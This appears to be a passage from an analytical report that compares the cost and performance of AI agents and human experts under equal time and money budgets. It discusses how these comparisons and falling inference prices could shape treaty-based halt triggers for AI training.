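| Measure | Value for the invented task | Main weakness |
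|---|---|---|
| Score at fixed spending | 70 at $10,000 | Misses later gains if the curve is still rising |
| Expenditure horizon | About $2,150 | No finite value if the agent wins at every budget |
| Human-relative cost | 0.1 at a score of 80 | Needs both sides to reach the target score |
| Cost-of-pass | None, because the task has no pass or fail | Infinite if the agent never succeeds |

The expenditure horizon is sensitive to small scoring errors when the two curves have similar slopes. In the invented example, the slopes are far apart, and overestimating the agent's score by 5 points at every budget moves the crossing from about $2,150 to $4,640. If the agent instead gained 20 points per tenfold increase in spending, close to the expert's 25, and the curves still crossed at $2,150, the same error would move the crossing to about $21,500.

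A better agent might outscore the expert at every budget. If its curve were s_A(x) = 20 + 25 log₁₀ x, it would lead by 40 points throughout, and the curves would never cross. The human-relative cost could still be calculated, and would be about 40 at every score, because the agent would always need about a fortieth of the expert's money. METR expects agents to reach this stage eventually, and notes that if they did so across frontier AI research, that research would be automated under many definitions. The lack of a crossing point would not affect a halt trigger, because the agent would meet the human standard at human cost, so the human-budget and any-budget rules would agree on the domain.

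Human-relative cost can also stop working as a measure when an agent is very capable. Nobody had solved the Erdős problems in Epoch AI's test when it chose them, so there was no human cost for the ratio. METR warns in its review that many human-based benchmarks will stop being useful as models become very good. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities of public models in AI research were getting harder to measure.

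Cost-of-pass can hide failures if a tester averages across tasks. The earlier model always solves one of two tasks and never the other. If it costs $1 an attempt, its average success rate of 50% gives a cost of $2 per correct answer, but the real costs are $1 for the first task and infinity for the second. The formula also leaves out the cost of recognising a correct answer. Erol and colleagues assume that qualified experts are nearly always right, which would be a poor assumption for the people who took ARC-AGI-2 and averaged 60%.

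All four measures depend on how the evaluator runs the test. A person plans differently for a day's work than for a week's, and an agent may too, so METR recommends telling both people and agents their budget and how the test scores them. An agent may score lower after spending the first $1,000 of a $10,000 budget than it would have if it had known it had only $1,000.

### Curves and the need for a verdict

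Inspectors enforcing a treaty need a yes-or-no answer on whether to stop a training run, and a chart that shows an agent ahead of humans at $1,000 and behind at $10,000 does not provide one. Such a chart could make enforcement harder, because a government that wanted to continue training could point to the budgets at which its system lost.

Supporters of curves can reply that somebody chooses a budget in any case. A tester who reports a single score has already picked a spending limit, perhaps to save money, and the parties may never learn how much it affected the verdict. A curve lets them measure performance separately from deciding which limit should count. Suppose an agreement requires a halt once a system matches humans in most of 20 domains, meaning at least 11. If a system does so in 9 domains at $1,000 per task, 10 at $10,000 and 13 at $100,000, the halt begins if the limit is $100,000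 but not if it is $10,000. The parties can see what they disagree about and argue openly for a limit. They would have to agree on it before the test, since afterwards each could support whichever limit gave the verdict it wanted.

This reply is convincing but limited. On this view, the curve helps in choosing a budget, but the treaty still has to specify one.

Curves are also expensive to produce. ARC Prize's 12 runs of GPT-6 Astra cost about $359,000 for a single test. Human curves are even rarer. METR notes that most benchmarks for AI research have no human baseline, or only a human score after 8 or 40 hours. One such score is enough to calculate a human-relative cost at that score, but not an expenditure horizon.

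A treaty body could save money by first testing every domain on a low budget. If the system matches humans in a domain at that budget, it also passes that domain under any higher limit, as long as the tester can still use the cheaper setting. The body would need more expensive runs only in the remaining domains, and could stop once the number of passes was clearly above or below the threshold for "most" domains.

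## Who wins when humans and AI get the same time and money

The choice of budget affects a halt trigger only in domains where it changes whether AI is judged to outperform humans. Few studies have given people and AI systems the same resources and compared their performance, and most of those cover AI research or programming. Their results have changed a great deal in two years.

### RE-Bench in 2024

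METR published RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, in November 2024. As the opening section mentioned, agents led on these tasks after two hours and human experts led after eight. In one task, the test-taker gets a language model whose embeddings (the numbers that represent each word) are in the wrong order, and has to restore as much of its performance as possible. In another, the test-taker has to write a faster program for a graphics chip. METR recorded 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts, who could use AI tools.

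With two hours each, the best agents scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher, and with 32 hours they scored about twice as high as the best agent. The 32 hours were a total across separate attempts. Each expert worked for eight hours, so the human result is the best of several people's work.

The winner therefore depended on when the tester stopped. The agents started quickly but gained much less from extra hours. That began to change within months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* counted an agent as successful on these tasks if it matched the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 7% of its runs and its successor, o3, in 40%.

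### TasteVal in 2026

In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) ran a similar contest with much newer models. To measure skill at choosing and interpreting experiments separately from programming skill, they had the person or model under test propose each experiment and a separate agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 write and run the code. The eight tasks include choosing training data, training and fine-tuning language models, and making a model resist hostile prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the details secret so that developers can't train on them. In an example they wrote but did not use, the task is to select the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

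Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100 chip and 120 hours of wall-clock time. Models could generate any number of tokens within those limits. The 24 human experts had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Jaffe and Sherburn paid each of them to read the relevant research for 4 to 16 hours beforehand, but did not let them use AI to design or interpret experiments.

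The human standard for each task is the best expert attempt. Experts made 24 attempts at eight tasks, or three per task on average. A model's result is instead its average over six runs per task, so the comparison favours the humans.

The main measure is the compute multiplier:

M = G_expert / G_model

G is the number of chip-hours each side needed to reach the worse of the two final scores. The side that did worse counts as needing all 40 hours. If a model passes the expert's final score after 20 hours, M = 40/20 = 2. If the model finishes behind and the expert passed the model's final score after 10 hours, M = 10/40 = 0.25. For the newest models, Jaffe and Sherburn measure M against Claude Opus 5.0 and then convert it to the human scale.

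They also compare final scores on a scale where a deliberately weak solution scores 0 and the best expert scores 1. Brackets in the table contain 95% confidence intervals.

| Model and setting | Compute multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | 2.30 (1.15 to 4.37) | 1.14 (1.01 to 1.31) |
| Claude Opus 5.0, maximum with extra thinking | 2.11 (1.47 to 2.96) | 1.29 (1.08 to 1.61) |
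| Claude Fable 5.1, maximum | 1.72 (0.75 to 3.70) | 1.09 (0.91 to 1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum | 1.60 (0.77 to 3.02) | 1.13 (0.94 to 1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5.0, maximum | 1.29 (0.69 to 2.33) | 1.11 (0.91 to 1.35) |
| Best human expert | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.0, medium | 0.97 (0.58 to 1.81) | 1.07 (0.87 to 1.36) |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum | 0.84 (0.45 to 1.78) | 1.01 (0.80 to 1.37) |
| Claude Opus 5.0, low | 0.58 (0.39 to 0.93) | 0.92 (0.72 to 1.16) |
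| GPT-5, high | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.21) | 0.53 (0.22 to 0.73) |
| o1, high | 0.07 (0.03 to 0.14) | 0.22 (0.06 to 0.48) |

Opus 5.5 needed less than half as much experimental computing as the best expert, but its final scores were only 14% higher on this scale. Fable 5.1, Astra and Opus 5.0 at its ordinary maximum setting were also ahead on average, but their intervals include 1, so they may only have matched the experts.

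Both sides got equal chip time in these comparisons, but the expert attempts cost far more. An average attempt cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with an expert, about 32 times as much. Both figures include chips at $2.50 an hour and the fees for all the AI agents involved, and the expert figure also includes wages at $119 an hour. Forty hours on the chip cost $100, about a third of the total for Opus 5.5 and about 1% of the total for an expert. The human standard for each task is the best of several attempts, three on average, so it cost about $27,000 per task.

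### Whether people still overtake with a larger budget

The RE-Bench pattern did not recur within TasteVal's limits. When Jaffe and Sherburn recalculated the results as if every attempt had ended after 10 chip-hours, Opus 5.5 already had a multiplier of at least 2.0, and the multiplier stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every longer limit up to 40. The experts' scores varied widely, and there was no clear evidence that a longer chip budget would have put them ahead. On the four tasks where Jaffe and Sherburn plotted scores against dollars, Opus 5.5 consistently outscored the humans for less money, so its expenditure horizon has no finite value on those tasks.

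Newer models also make better use of the later hours. After 30 chip-hours, 43% of Fable 5.1's runs still found an improvement, compared with 21% of GPT-5's. Older models such as o1 often kept their first working solution and only adjusted its settings.

People still overtake agents elsewhere. In METR's NanoGPT study, human contributors did better than Opus 4.8 on budgets above about $3,300, perhaps because earlier entrants had already found the easier improvements.

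Spending could also decide the winner in TasteVal, but at budgets far below the cost of an expert. Opus 5.0 was clearly behind the experts at its low reasoning setting and about level at its maximum. It was clearly ahead when Jaffe and Sherburn used a harness that kept it thinking until a running experiment finished or it had produced 200,000 tokens. On the six tasks used to compare settings, the extra thinking raised the multiplier by a factor of 1.38 over the ordinary maximum and the cost by 53%. The interval for the 1.38 factor runs from 0.86 to 2.18, so the benefit is uncertain.

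The version with extra thinking cost roughly $400 a run, 42% more than Opus 5.5. One expert attempt costs more than 20 such runs, so the human-budget rule and the any-budget rule would both count this domain. A tester who chose the low setting to save money would wrongly conclude that the experts were better.

Changing the task affected the result at least as much as changing the budget. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method, so the model had to guess how they would judge its work. The multiplier for Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts knew the scoring method when they did the tasks, so 0.54 is a lower bound on how the model compares with people under the same conditions. With only four tasks, the drop is also not statistically significant. But researchers at AI companies often have to invent their own measures of progress, and a win on clearly scored tasks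 is weaker evidence of how AI would do at that work.

The tasks also demanded little originality. Jaffe and Sherburn classified 540 of the models' final submissions and found none with a component new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either. People might still do better than the models on longer projects that require new ideas, but a test limited to 40 hours on one chip can't show whether they would.

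### The price of a successful run

METR's time-horizon tests, which include tasks outside AI research, show a similar gap in cost. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* values an expert's time at $143.61 an hour, based on the average pay of a mid-level engineer at Google. More than 80% of the agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a person would have charged for the same task. For an eight-hour task, that would be less than $115, compared with $1,149 for the person.

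A budget set at human cost would therefore rarely have stopped these agents. Most could have spent ten times as much and still cost no more than a person. It's less clear that the extra money would have improved their results much. All the models in METR's cost analysis did better with more tokens, but most levelled off far below the limit.

The cost figure leaves out failed runs. If each run costs a tenth of what a person is paid for the task, but only one run in ten succeeds, the agent costs as much per success as the person, not counting the cost of checking its work. METR published these figures in 2025, and they cover models from that year and earlier.

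### Review and rework in GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) shows how much checking can add to the time and cost of using a model. It compares models with experienced professionals on tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Experts in the same occupation choose the better of the two pieces of work without knowing which is the model's.

A professional took 404 minutes per task on average, at a cost of $361. Counting only inference, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting was 90 times as fast and cost about 76 cents, or 1/474 as much. But the experts judged its work at least as good as the professional's only about 39% of the time. A user would have to check each piece, which took an expert 109 minutes and cost $86.

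Let H be the cost of the human's work, A the cost of the AI's attempt, R the cost of a review and w the share of attempts that are good enough. If the user tries the model once and has a professional redo the work when it falls short, the expected cost is

A + R + (1 − w)H

For GPT-5, that is $0.76 + $86 + 0.61 × $361, or about $307. If the user instead keeps asking the model for new attempts and reviews each one until it is good enough, the expected cost is

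(A + R) / w

which comes to about $222. The same formulas work for time.

| What the comparison counts | GPT-5's advantage in time | GPT-5's advantage in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Inference only | 90 times | 474 times |
| One attempt, review, and human rework if needed | 1.12 times | 1.18 times |
| Repeated attempts, with a review of each | 1.39 times | 1.63 times |

Almost all of AI's advantage disappears once review and rework are counted. GPT-4o, an older model, produced good enough work only 12.5% of the time, and trying it once, then reviewing and reworking the result, took longer than doing the job without AI. The figures for repeated attempts are probably optimistic, because the model may be unable to do some tasks no matter how many attempts it gets.

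A better model would save more, but the cost of review limits how much. Even if every attempt were good enough, the user would still pay about $87, roughly a quarter of the original $361. To save more, the user would have to review less of the work or find a cheaper way to review it.

Because review is expensive, spending more on inference can also save money. Suppose that spending $20 per attempt instead of 76 cents raised the share of acceptable work from 39% to 60%. The average cost of getting acceptable work through repeated attempts would fall from $222 to ($20 + $86 for review) / 0.6, or about $177, even though inference would cost 26 times as much per attempt. A test that keeps token costs low may therefore not reflect how a sensible employer would use the model.

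### Speed and parallel work

A system can stay within a cost limit and still exceed a time limit. The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, has two sessions of 4.5 hours with three problems in each. In July 2024, Google DeepMind reported that its systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had together solved four of that year's six problems, enough for a silver medal. Experts had translated the problems into a formal mathematical language for the systems, which solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days on the others. With the same time limit as the contestants, the systems would have earned no points for any solution they finished after the session ended.

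A year later, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a new model had solved five of the six problems in the 2025 contest, a gold-medal score. Both models worked from the ordinary wording of the problems and finished within the 4.5-hour sessions. Google's model explored several lines of reasoning at once. A deadline does little to restrict this, because a developer with more chips can fit more work into the same hours. The results meet an equal-time condition but may not meet an equal-cost one, which is hard to define here because the contestants aren't paid.

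In TasteVal, models and experts were much closer in speed than in cost. The median model run took 48 hours, and the median expert worked for 67 hours. Experiments took up most of the model's time. Each run normally had to use 40 hours on the chip, so a model that thought instantly would have finished only about eight hours sooner. The gap is wider in calendar time, because a model can work through the night and 67 hours is more than eight full working days for a person. An agreement with a time limit would have to specify whether it means working hours or elapsed hours.

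Adding agents to meet a deadline can make the work slower. *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (Samway, D'souza and colleagues, 2026) compared teams with single agents on 200 programming tasks. In each task, the agents have to write a program that behaves the same way as an existing one. They can run the existing program and read its documentation but can't see its code. In each team, a lead agent divides the job among workers, usually four or five, and combines their results.

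Teams of GPT-5.6 Sol agents scored higher than a single Sol agent but cost three to seven times as much. When the lead agent waited for its workers, the team took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as one agent. When the lead kept working in the meantime, the team took 1.4 times as long with minimal instructions and 3.1 times as long with detailed ones. The fastest teams, those with minimal instructions and a lead that kept working, scored about 6 points lower than teams with the same instructions whose lead waited. In the runs that Samway and colleagues inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished.

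The teams probably took longer because they did more work. They used their tools between 44 and 140 times per task, compared with about 20 times for a single agent. They explored and tested more, and the lead then had to combine their work. A team that divided a fixed amount of work might finish sooner than a single agent.

How a team spends its money matters as much as how much it spends. Samway and colleagues measure this with

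η = (R_team − R_solo) / (C_team − C_solo)

where R is the score and C is the cost, and they report η as points gained per extra $100. When Sol workers only explored the program and planned, η was 3.8, and the team scored as well as one whose workers helped at every stage, for half the cost. With planners running Luna, a cheaper model from the same family, η rose to 51. But when Luna workers wrote the code, η was −12, because the team cost more than a single Sol agent and scored lower.

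In a single trial by Samway and colleagues, a Sol lead with 16 Luna planners came within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team of about five agents, at 70% lower cost. A tester with a fixed budget who knew only the all-Sol design could therefore fail a system that would pass with a cheaper team. The study did not test human programmers, so it does not show whether people would have done better.

### What belongs on each side's bill

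Jaffe and Sherburn count the cost of chips for both the human and the AI, METR's time-horizon comparison leaves out the cost of failed runs, and GDPval's headline figures leave out the cost of review. A fair comparison would include the same kinds of cost for the human and the AI.

| Cost | Human side | AI side |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | Wages, including time spent reading and planning | Tokens for every agent involved |
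| Training | Education and experience, partly repaid through wages | Training the model, partly repaid through token prices |
| Failed attempts | Pay for people who do not finish | Tokens for unsuccessful runs |
| Experiments | Chips, equipment and materials | Chips, equipment and materials |
| Checking | Review by a colleague | Review by an expert, and rework |

The cost of training a model is hard to assign to a single task because each task's share depends on how many tasks the model performs. If a developer spends $1 billion on training and customers use the model for 500 million tasks, each task's share is $2. If the developer trained it for only 1,000 important tasks, each share would be $1 million. An employer rarely pays this cost separately, because the price of tokens already covers some of it, just as a professional's fee covers some of the cost of her education. Adding the full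 cost of training to the retail price would count part of it twice. It makes sense to leave out training when judging how widely people will use an existing model, because the developer has already spent that money.

Comparing hours instead of wages hides the cost of human expertise. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, podcast host Daniel Filan points out that someone who knows how to solve a simple differential equation may take no longer than someone multiplying two-digit numbers by hand. The equation is harder in the sense that fewer people have the background knowledge. Rein, a METR researcher, replies that METR wants to separate a task's length from the expertise it requires. That is reasonable for a time horizon, but a cost comparison should include expertise. Wages roughly account for it because people with rare skills can charge more.

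Failed attempts are easy to leave out of human costs too. METR bases its task lengths on successful attempts, but only 286 of 558 human attempts at its longer tasks succeeded. An employer would also have paid for the other 272. If they cost as much as the successes, counting them would nearly double the human cost per success. METR thinks many of the people who failed could have done the work but gave up early because its payment scheme made it more profitable to switch tasks. Rein told AXRP that using the failures properly would take more people per task.

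The cost of the human work should also include preparation. At $119 an hour, the 4 to 16 hours of reading by each TasteVal expert would cost $476 to $1,904, more than a whole run of Opus 5.5.

Some of the AI's costs in TasteVal came from the design of the test. When a single Opus 4.8 agent both chose the experiments and wrote the code, it did about as well as the setup that divided these tasks, for $101 in model fees instead of $190. In preliminary trials, a small change to how the harness reused earlier text cut the fees for the model under test to about a fifth without affecting its scores. A published cost for an AI system may therefore be well above what a careful user would pay.

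The choice of worker can matter more than any of these items. METR gave agents and outside contractors several real problems from one of its software projects, and compared them with the staff who maintained it. In one problem, a program crashed because a folder was missing. A maintainer fixed it in 5 minutes and a contractor in 81. o1's fixes averaged 0.875 out of 1 over six runs, where 0.75 meant that staff could accept the work despite small flaws. Across all the problems, a maintainer needed about 3.5 minutes to check an agent's attempt.

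At $143.61 an hour, the contractor's fix cost $194, the maintainer's cost $12, and checking the agent's version cost about $8. The agent is therefore cheaper than the contractor if its inference costs less than $186, but cheaper than the maintainer only if its inference costs less than $4. METR did not price the problem this way, and the check was probably quicker than average because the problem was easy.

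A colleague might also have reviewed the maintainer's own fix. If that review took as long as checking the agent's fix, the cost of checking would cancel out and the agent could spend $12. The contractor's price would still be 16 times the maintainer's, so an agreement limiting AI to "human cost" would have to specify whether that meant the contractor's or the maintainer's.

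## Whether expensive capabilities stay expensive

Once an agreement specifies whether to use the contractor's price or the maintainer's, the price of human work changes slowly, because wages do. The price of AI work can change much more in the same time. If it falls quickly, a result that passes only under the any-budget rule today will soon be cheap enough to pass under the human-budget rule too, and the main difference between the rules will be when a halt begins. If it falls slowly, the two rules could lead to different conclusions about some domains for decades.

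### The falling cost of a fixed score

Researchers measure how fast AI gets cheaper by picking a test score and finding the cheapest model that reaches it at each date. Roodman (2026) did this for Epoch AI in *The plunging price of thought*, using five tests of mathematics, science and games of skill, and found that the cost of a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that rate, a result that costs $1 at the start of a year costs about 8 cents at the end.

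Some scores have become cheaper much faster than that. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series scored 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for 0.04 cents a question, a 725-fold drop in cost.

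The cost of reaching a given score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it, at 66% a quarter, or a factor of 75 a year. Two years later it falls by 32% a quarter, or a factor of 4.7 a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. The early rate matters more for a halt trigger, because the delay between the two rules starts when a system first matches people at any price.

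Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues at MIT FutureTech, a research group, used a different method and found a somewhat slower fall. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) multiplies the tokens each model used on a test by the lowest price on offer at the time, then fits

log P = β₀ + β₁ logit(S) + β₂ t

where P is the cost of running the test, S is the score and t is the date. The logit, ln(S / (1 − S)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, where further gains are harder. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in cost for a fixed score. The results below cover April 2024 to November 2025 and include only models that were cheaper or better than everything before them.

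| Test | Yearly fall in cost | 90% interval | Data points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science | 5.3 times | 2.4 to 11.5 | 53 |
| Mock AIME, mathematics | 11.7 times | 5.3 to 25.9 | 42 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software | 4.7 times | 0.7 to 32.2 | 13 |

The software estimate is too uncertain to rule out a rise in cost. The cost of achieving a given GPQA Diamond score fell faster for higher scores, by a factor of about 31 a year in the highest range and 1.7 in the lowest.

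Both studies count the cost of a whole test because the price of a token can be misleading. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at equal performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. But a reasoning model with cheap tokens may use so many that each answer costs more. The total cost can also fall while the price per token rises. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath in April 2025, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell by a factor of about three rather than nine.

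### Zhu's slower index

In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) of the Oxford Internet Institute estimates that the price per token at a given level of capability fell by only about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Zhu combined results from 64 benchmarks into a single capability score for each model, then estimated how prices changed for models with the same score. The estimates ranged from 29% to 59% a year under other reasonable ways of handling errors in the capability scores and choosing the benchmarks that link older models to newer ones.

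Much of the gap between 40% a year and 13-fold a year probably comes from what each study measures. Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale, while Epoch AI tracks the cheapest model that reaches a given score. Zhu's index also doesn't account for models using fewer tokens. When Zhu tracked only the cheapest model above a fairly high level of capability, the price per token fell by about 57% a year, still far short of Epoch AI's rate. The cheapest system is a better guide than the market as a whole for a halt trigger, because one system that passes at human cost is enough to set it off.

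The rate also depends on the period chosen. Half of the fall came in February and September 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. Starting the calculation one month later would lower the yearly fall to 35%. From January to July 2026, the index did not fall. Zhu concludes that the rate describes those 18 months and does not support a forecast.

The price of a completed task would be more useful than the price of a token, but Zhu's data can't show whether the price per task is rising or falling. The first version of the paper reported a result on this, which Zhu withdrew in the November 2026 version. The revised estimates depend on the starting month and the method.

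| First month | Yearly change in price per task | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | +36% | −46% to +326% |
| September 2025 | +120% | −15% to +475% |
| March 2026 | −38% | −77% to +86% |

The main problem is that Zhu's source counted tokens per task only once, in July or August 2026. Zhu had to apply those counts to every earlier month, so the series can't show a model becoming more or less efficient over time. It also includes only 14 of the 87 models that Epoch AI identified as the cheapest way to reach some score. These estimates therefore do not contradict Epoch AI's 13-fold fall.

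### What ARC scores cost

On ARC-AGI-2, the cost of a correct answer fell about a hundredfold within 2025. OpenAI's o3 cost about $87 per solved task, while the best entry in that year's ARC Prize competition cost about 83 cents. But the entrants built their system for these puzzles. Their figure is also the price of computing time, while o3's is a retail price. General-purpose models may not have become cheaper at the same rate.

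A cost trend can depend heavily on its starting figure. For o3-preview's 87.5% score on ARC-AGI-1, Gundlach and colleagues use ARC Prize's original estimate of about $3,000 per task, which ARC Prize later changed to about $30,000 and then to $4,560. If a later model reached the same score for $1 per task, the cost would have fallen by a factor of 3,000, 30,000 or 4,560, depending on the estimate used.

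### Ord's argument about rising costs

Setting a new record gets more expensive over time, even as the cost of matching an old score falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on their three tests rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both trends can hold at once. If the price of inference falls to a tenth but the next improvement takes 100 times as much inference, the best result costs ten times as much as the previous one did.

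In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Toby Ord summarises his essays arguing that most recent gains in reasoning come from using more compute each time a model runs. The cost of AI agents may also be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. Spending can't keep multiplying forever, so he expects added compute to contribute perhaps half as much to progress as it has since 2020, with "appreciable slowing" from 2027 onwards.

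Part of Ord's argument concerns reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model attempts tasks and the developer rewards success. He compared two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. Using 100 times as much inference raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to 80%, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, developers would need 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference. If he is right, inference will often be the cheaper way to improve a model, and new capabilities will tend to arrive at a high price per use.

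Epoch AI agrees that new capabilities can be expensive at first but doubts that they stay expensive. All the models in Ord's analysis of agent costs were the best available when they came out, so it couldn't show how quickly cheaper models matched them. In February 2026, before its larger study, Epoch AI estimated that the cost of a given capability falls by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 each year. If the cost fell tenfold each year, a program that an AI system could first write for $50,000 would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years. Epoch AI also considers the evidence on reinforcement learning thin, because OpenAI removed the numbers from the charts' compute axes and because better training methods can more than double the slope.

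Another reply, which Epoch AI credits to the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is that even before prices fall, the cost of using AI should be compared with what people would charge for the same task. People charge more for longer tasks, so a rising bill for AI does not by itself show that AI is getting more expensive relative to people. The table illustrates this with invented figures.

| Model and task | Human price | AI cost | AI cost as a share of human price |
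|---|---|---|---|
| Old model, one-hour task | $100 | $5 | 5% |
| New model, ten-hour task, cost grows with length | $1,000 | $50 | 5% |
| New model, ten-hour task, cost grows faster | $1,000 | $500 | 50% |

The AI's cost rises in both cases. If it stays at 5% of the human cost, AI keeps its price advantage as developers move on to longer and longer tasks. If it rises to 50%, another tenfold increase in that share would make the AI five times as expensive as a person. Only the second case supports Ord's worry, and only in that case would the human-budget rule start to exclude what the newest systems can do.

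The available evidence is mixed. METR found that more than 80% of agents' successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human would, but that doesn't show whether AI's cost is rising relative to a human's. AISI's comparison of tokens with human working time suggests that a task ten times as long takes 5 to 10 times as many tokens, which would keep AI's relative cost steady or reduce it. However, AISI used only the successful run with the fewest tokens on each task.

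Fixed tests give Ord more support, because their questions don't get longer and the price of having a human answer them stays about the same. Gundlach and colleagues found that scores on GPQA Diamond, a science test, improved only about half as fast after adjusting for the cost of running the test. On the mathematics and software tests, the best models' scores rose just 14% and 12% faster than cost-adjusted scores. Extra spending therefore seems to explain much of the progress on GPQA Diamond but little of it on the other two tests.

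Ord says that METR's limited cost data gave him only "weak evidence of a noisy trend". Researchers could get better data by running several generations of models on tasks of different lengths, at several budgets, and recording the cost of every run, including the failures. They would also need to pay skilled people to do the same tasks. They could then compare how long a task each generation completes, at the same success rate, for 5% of the human price. If that length keeps growing, the gains don't depend on spending a larger share of a human wage. If it stays flat and only the results at 50% or 100% of the human price improve, Ord is right that the gains come from spending more.

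### How long the human-budget rule delays a halt

Suppose an AI system matches people in a domain but costs R times as much, and the cost of that performance falls by a factor of f each year. After t years, the ratio is R / fᵗ. It reaches 1, or equal cost, when

t = ln R / ln f

By this calculation, a system that costs 100 times as much as a person would match the person's cost in 2.9 years if costs fall by a factor of 5 each year, 2.0 years if they fall by a factor of 10, and 1.2 years if they fall by a factor of 50. The table also includes other starting ratios, and Epoch AI's average rate and Zhu's.

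| Yearly fall in cost | 10 times human cost | 100 times human cost | 1,000 times human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 times | 0.6 years | 1.2 years | 1.8 years |
| 13 times (Epoch AI) | 0.9 years | 1.8 years | 2.7 years |
| 10 times | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 5 times | 1.4 years | 2.9 years | 4.3 years |
| 40% (Zhu, per token) | 4.5 years | 9.0 years | 13.5 years |

The time it takes for AI to match the human cost of a task grows slowly with the starting cost. If costs fall tenfold each year, a system that starts at 1,000 times the human cost takes only a year longer than one that starts at 100 times. GPT-6 Astra costs about ten times as much as a human per completed ARC-AGI-3 game, so at that rate a successor would match the human cost in about a year.

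Costs fall fastest at first, so a constant rate is a simplification. If the decline slows steadily from Epoch AI's initial factor of 75 a year to a factor of 4.7 a year after two years, costs fall a hundredfold in about 1.4 years, instead of 1.8 years at Epoch AI's average rate. But if the cost of record results keeps rising, each new capability may start further above the human price and take longer to fall to it.

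A halt begins once a majority of domains pass, so the relevant delay is that of the domain that completes the majority. In the earlier example, a system matched people in 10 of 20 domains at $10,000 per task and in 13 at $100,000, and the halt required 11. If costs fell tenfold in every domain, all 13 would pass at $10,000 and the halt would begin, but it might not if costs fell quickly only in mathematics and programming.

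### The opening example after a tenfold fall

The agent in the opening example scores 70 for $10,000 and 80 for $100,000, while the expert scores 80 for $10,000. If the price of running the agent falls tenfold, every point on its score curve moves to a tenth of the old budget:

s_A(x) = 30 + 10 log₁₀(10x) = 40 + 10 log₁₀ x

With $10,000, the agent now scores 40 + 10 × 4 = 80, the same as the expert. The expenditure horizon, where the curves cross, moves from about $2,150 to $10,000. The agent passes under the human-budget rule without further training, and its $10,000 run uses the same inference compute as the old $100,000 run.

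The price of an existing model rarely falls that fast. Zhu found that when an index follows the same models over time, their prices fall by only about 7% a year. At that rate, a tenfold fall would take more than 30 years. Gundlach and colleagues found just one case in their data of a developer changing the price of a proprietary model. Cheaper chips could make prices fall faster. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year, and if the developer passed on the whole saving, a tenfold fall would take about six and a half years. More efficient software for running the model would shorten that further, and a developer could always cut its price overnight.

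The rapid falls in cost that researchers measure come mostly from new models that match old ones for less money. Developers could still train such models under the human-budget rule but not under the any-budget rule. The delay in the table is therefore short partly because developers spend it training cheaper models, which supporters of an early halt want to prevent.

### Why the fall may slow

Very small models may never become capable agents, however well developers train them. Epoch AI expects such a minimum size to exist, which would limit how cheap a given capability can get. It also warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* repeats a similar warning from Epoch AI's larger study that developers may tune models to popular tests. A cheap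 model that matches an expensive one on GPQA Diamond may not match it on the untested work relevant to a treaty.

The cost record is also short. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out that Epoch AI tracked costs only from 2023 and extrapolated the earlier years. Demand could also outgrow the supply of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argues that a shortage is probably near if current trends continue, especially for agents that process large amounts of text. A shortage would raise the price of the most capable systems, while everyday users would move to smaller models, which Epoch AI still expects to catch up quickly with today's best.

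Some of the past fall in prices may reflect business decisions that companies can reverse. In a comment on Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr argues that investors have allowed AI companies to sell at a loss, so the curve would probably be flatter if it included those losses. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or froze their token prices within six weeks. Companies that compete this way may raise prices again when investors want profits.

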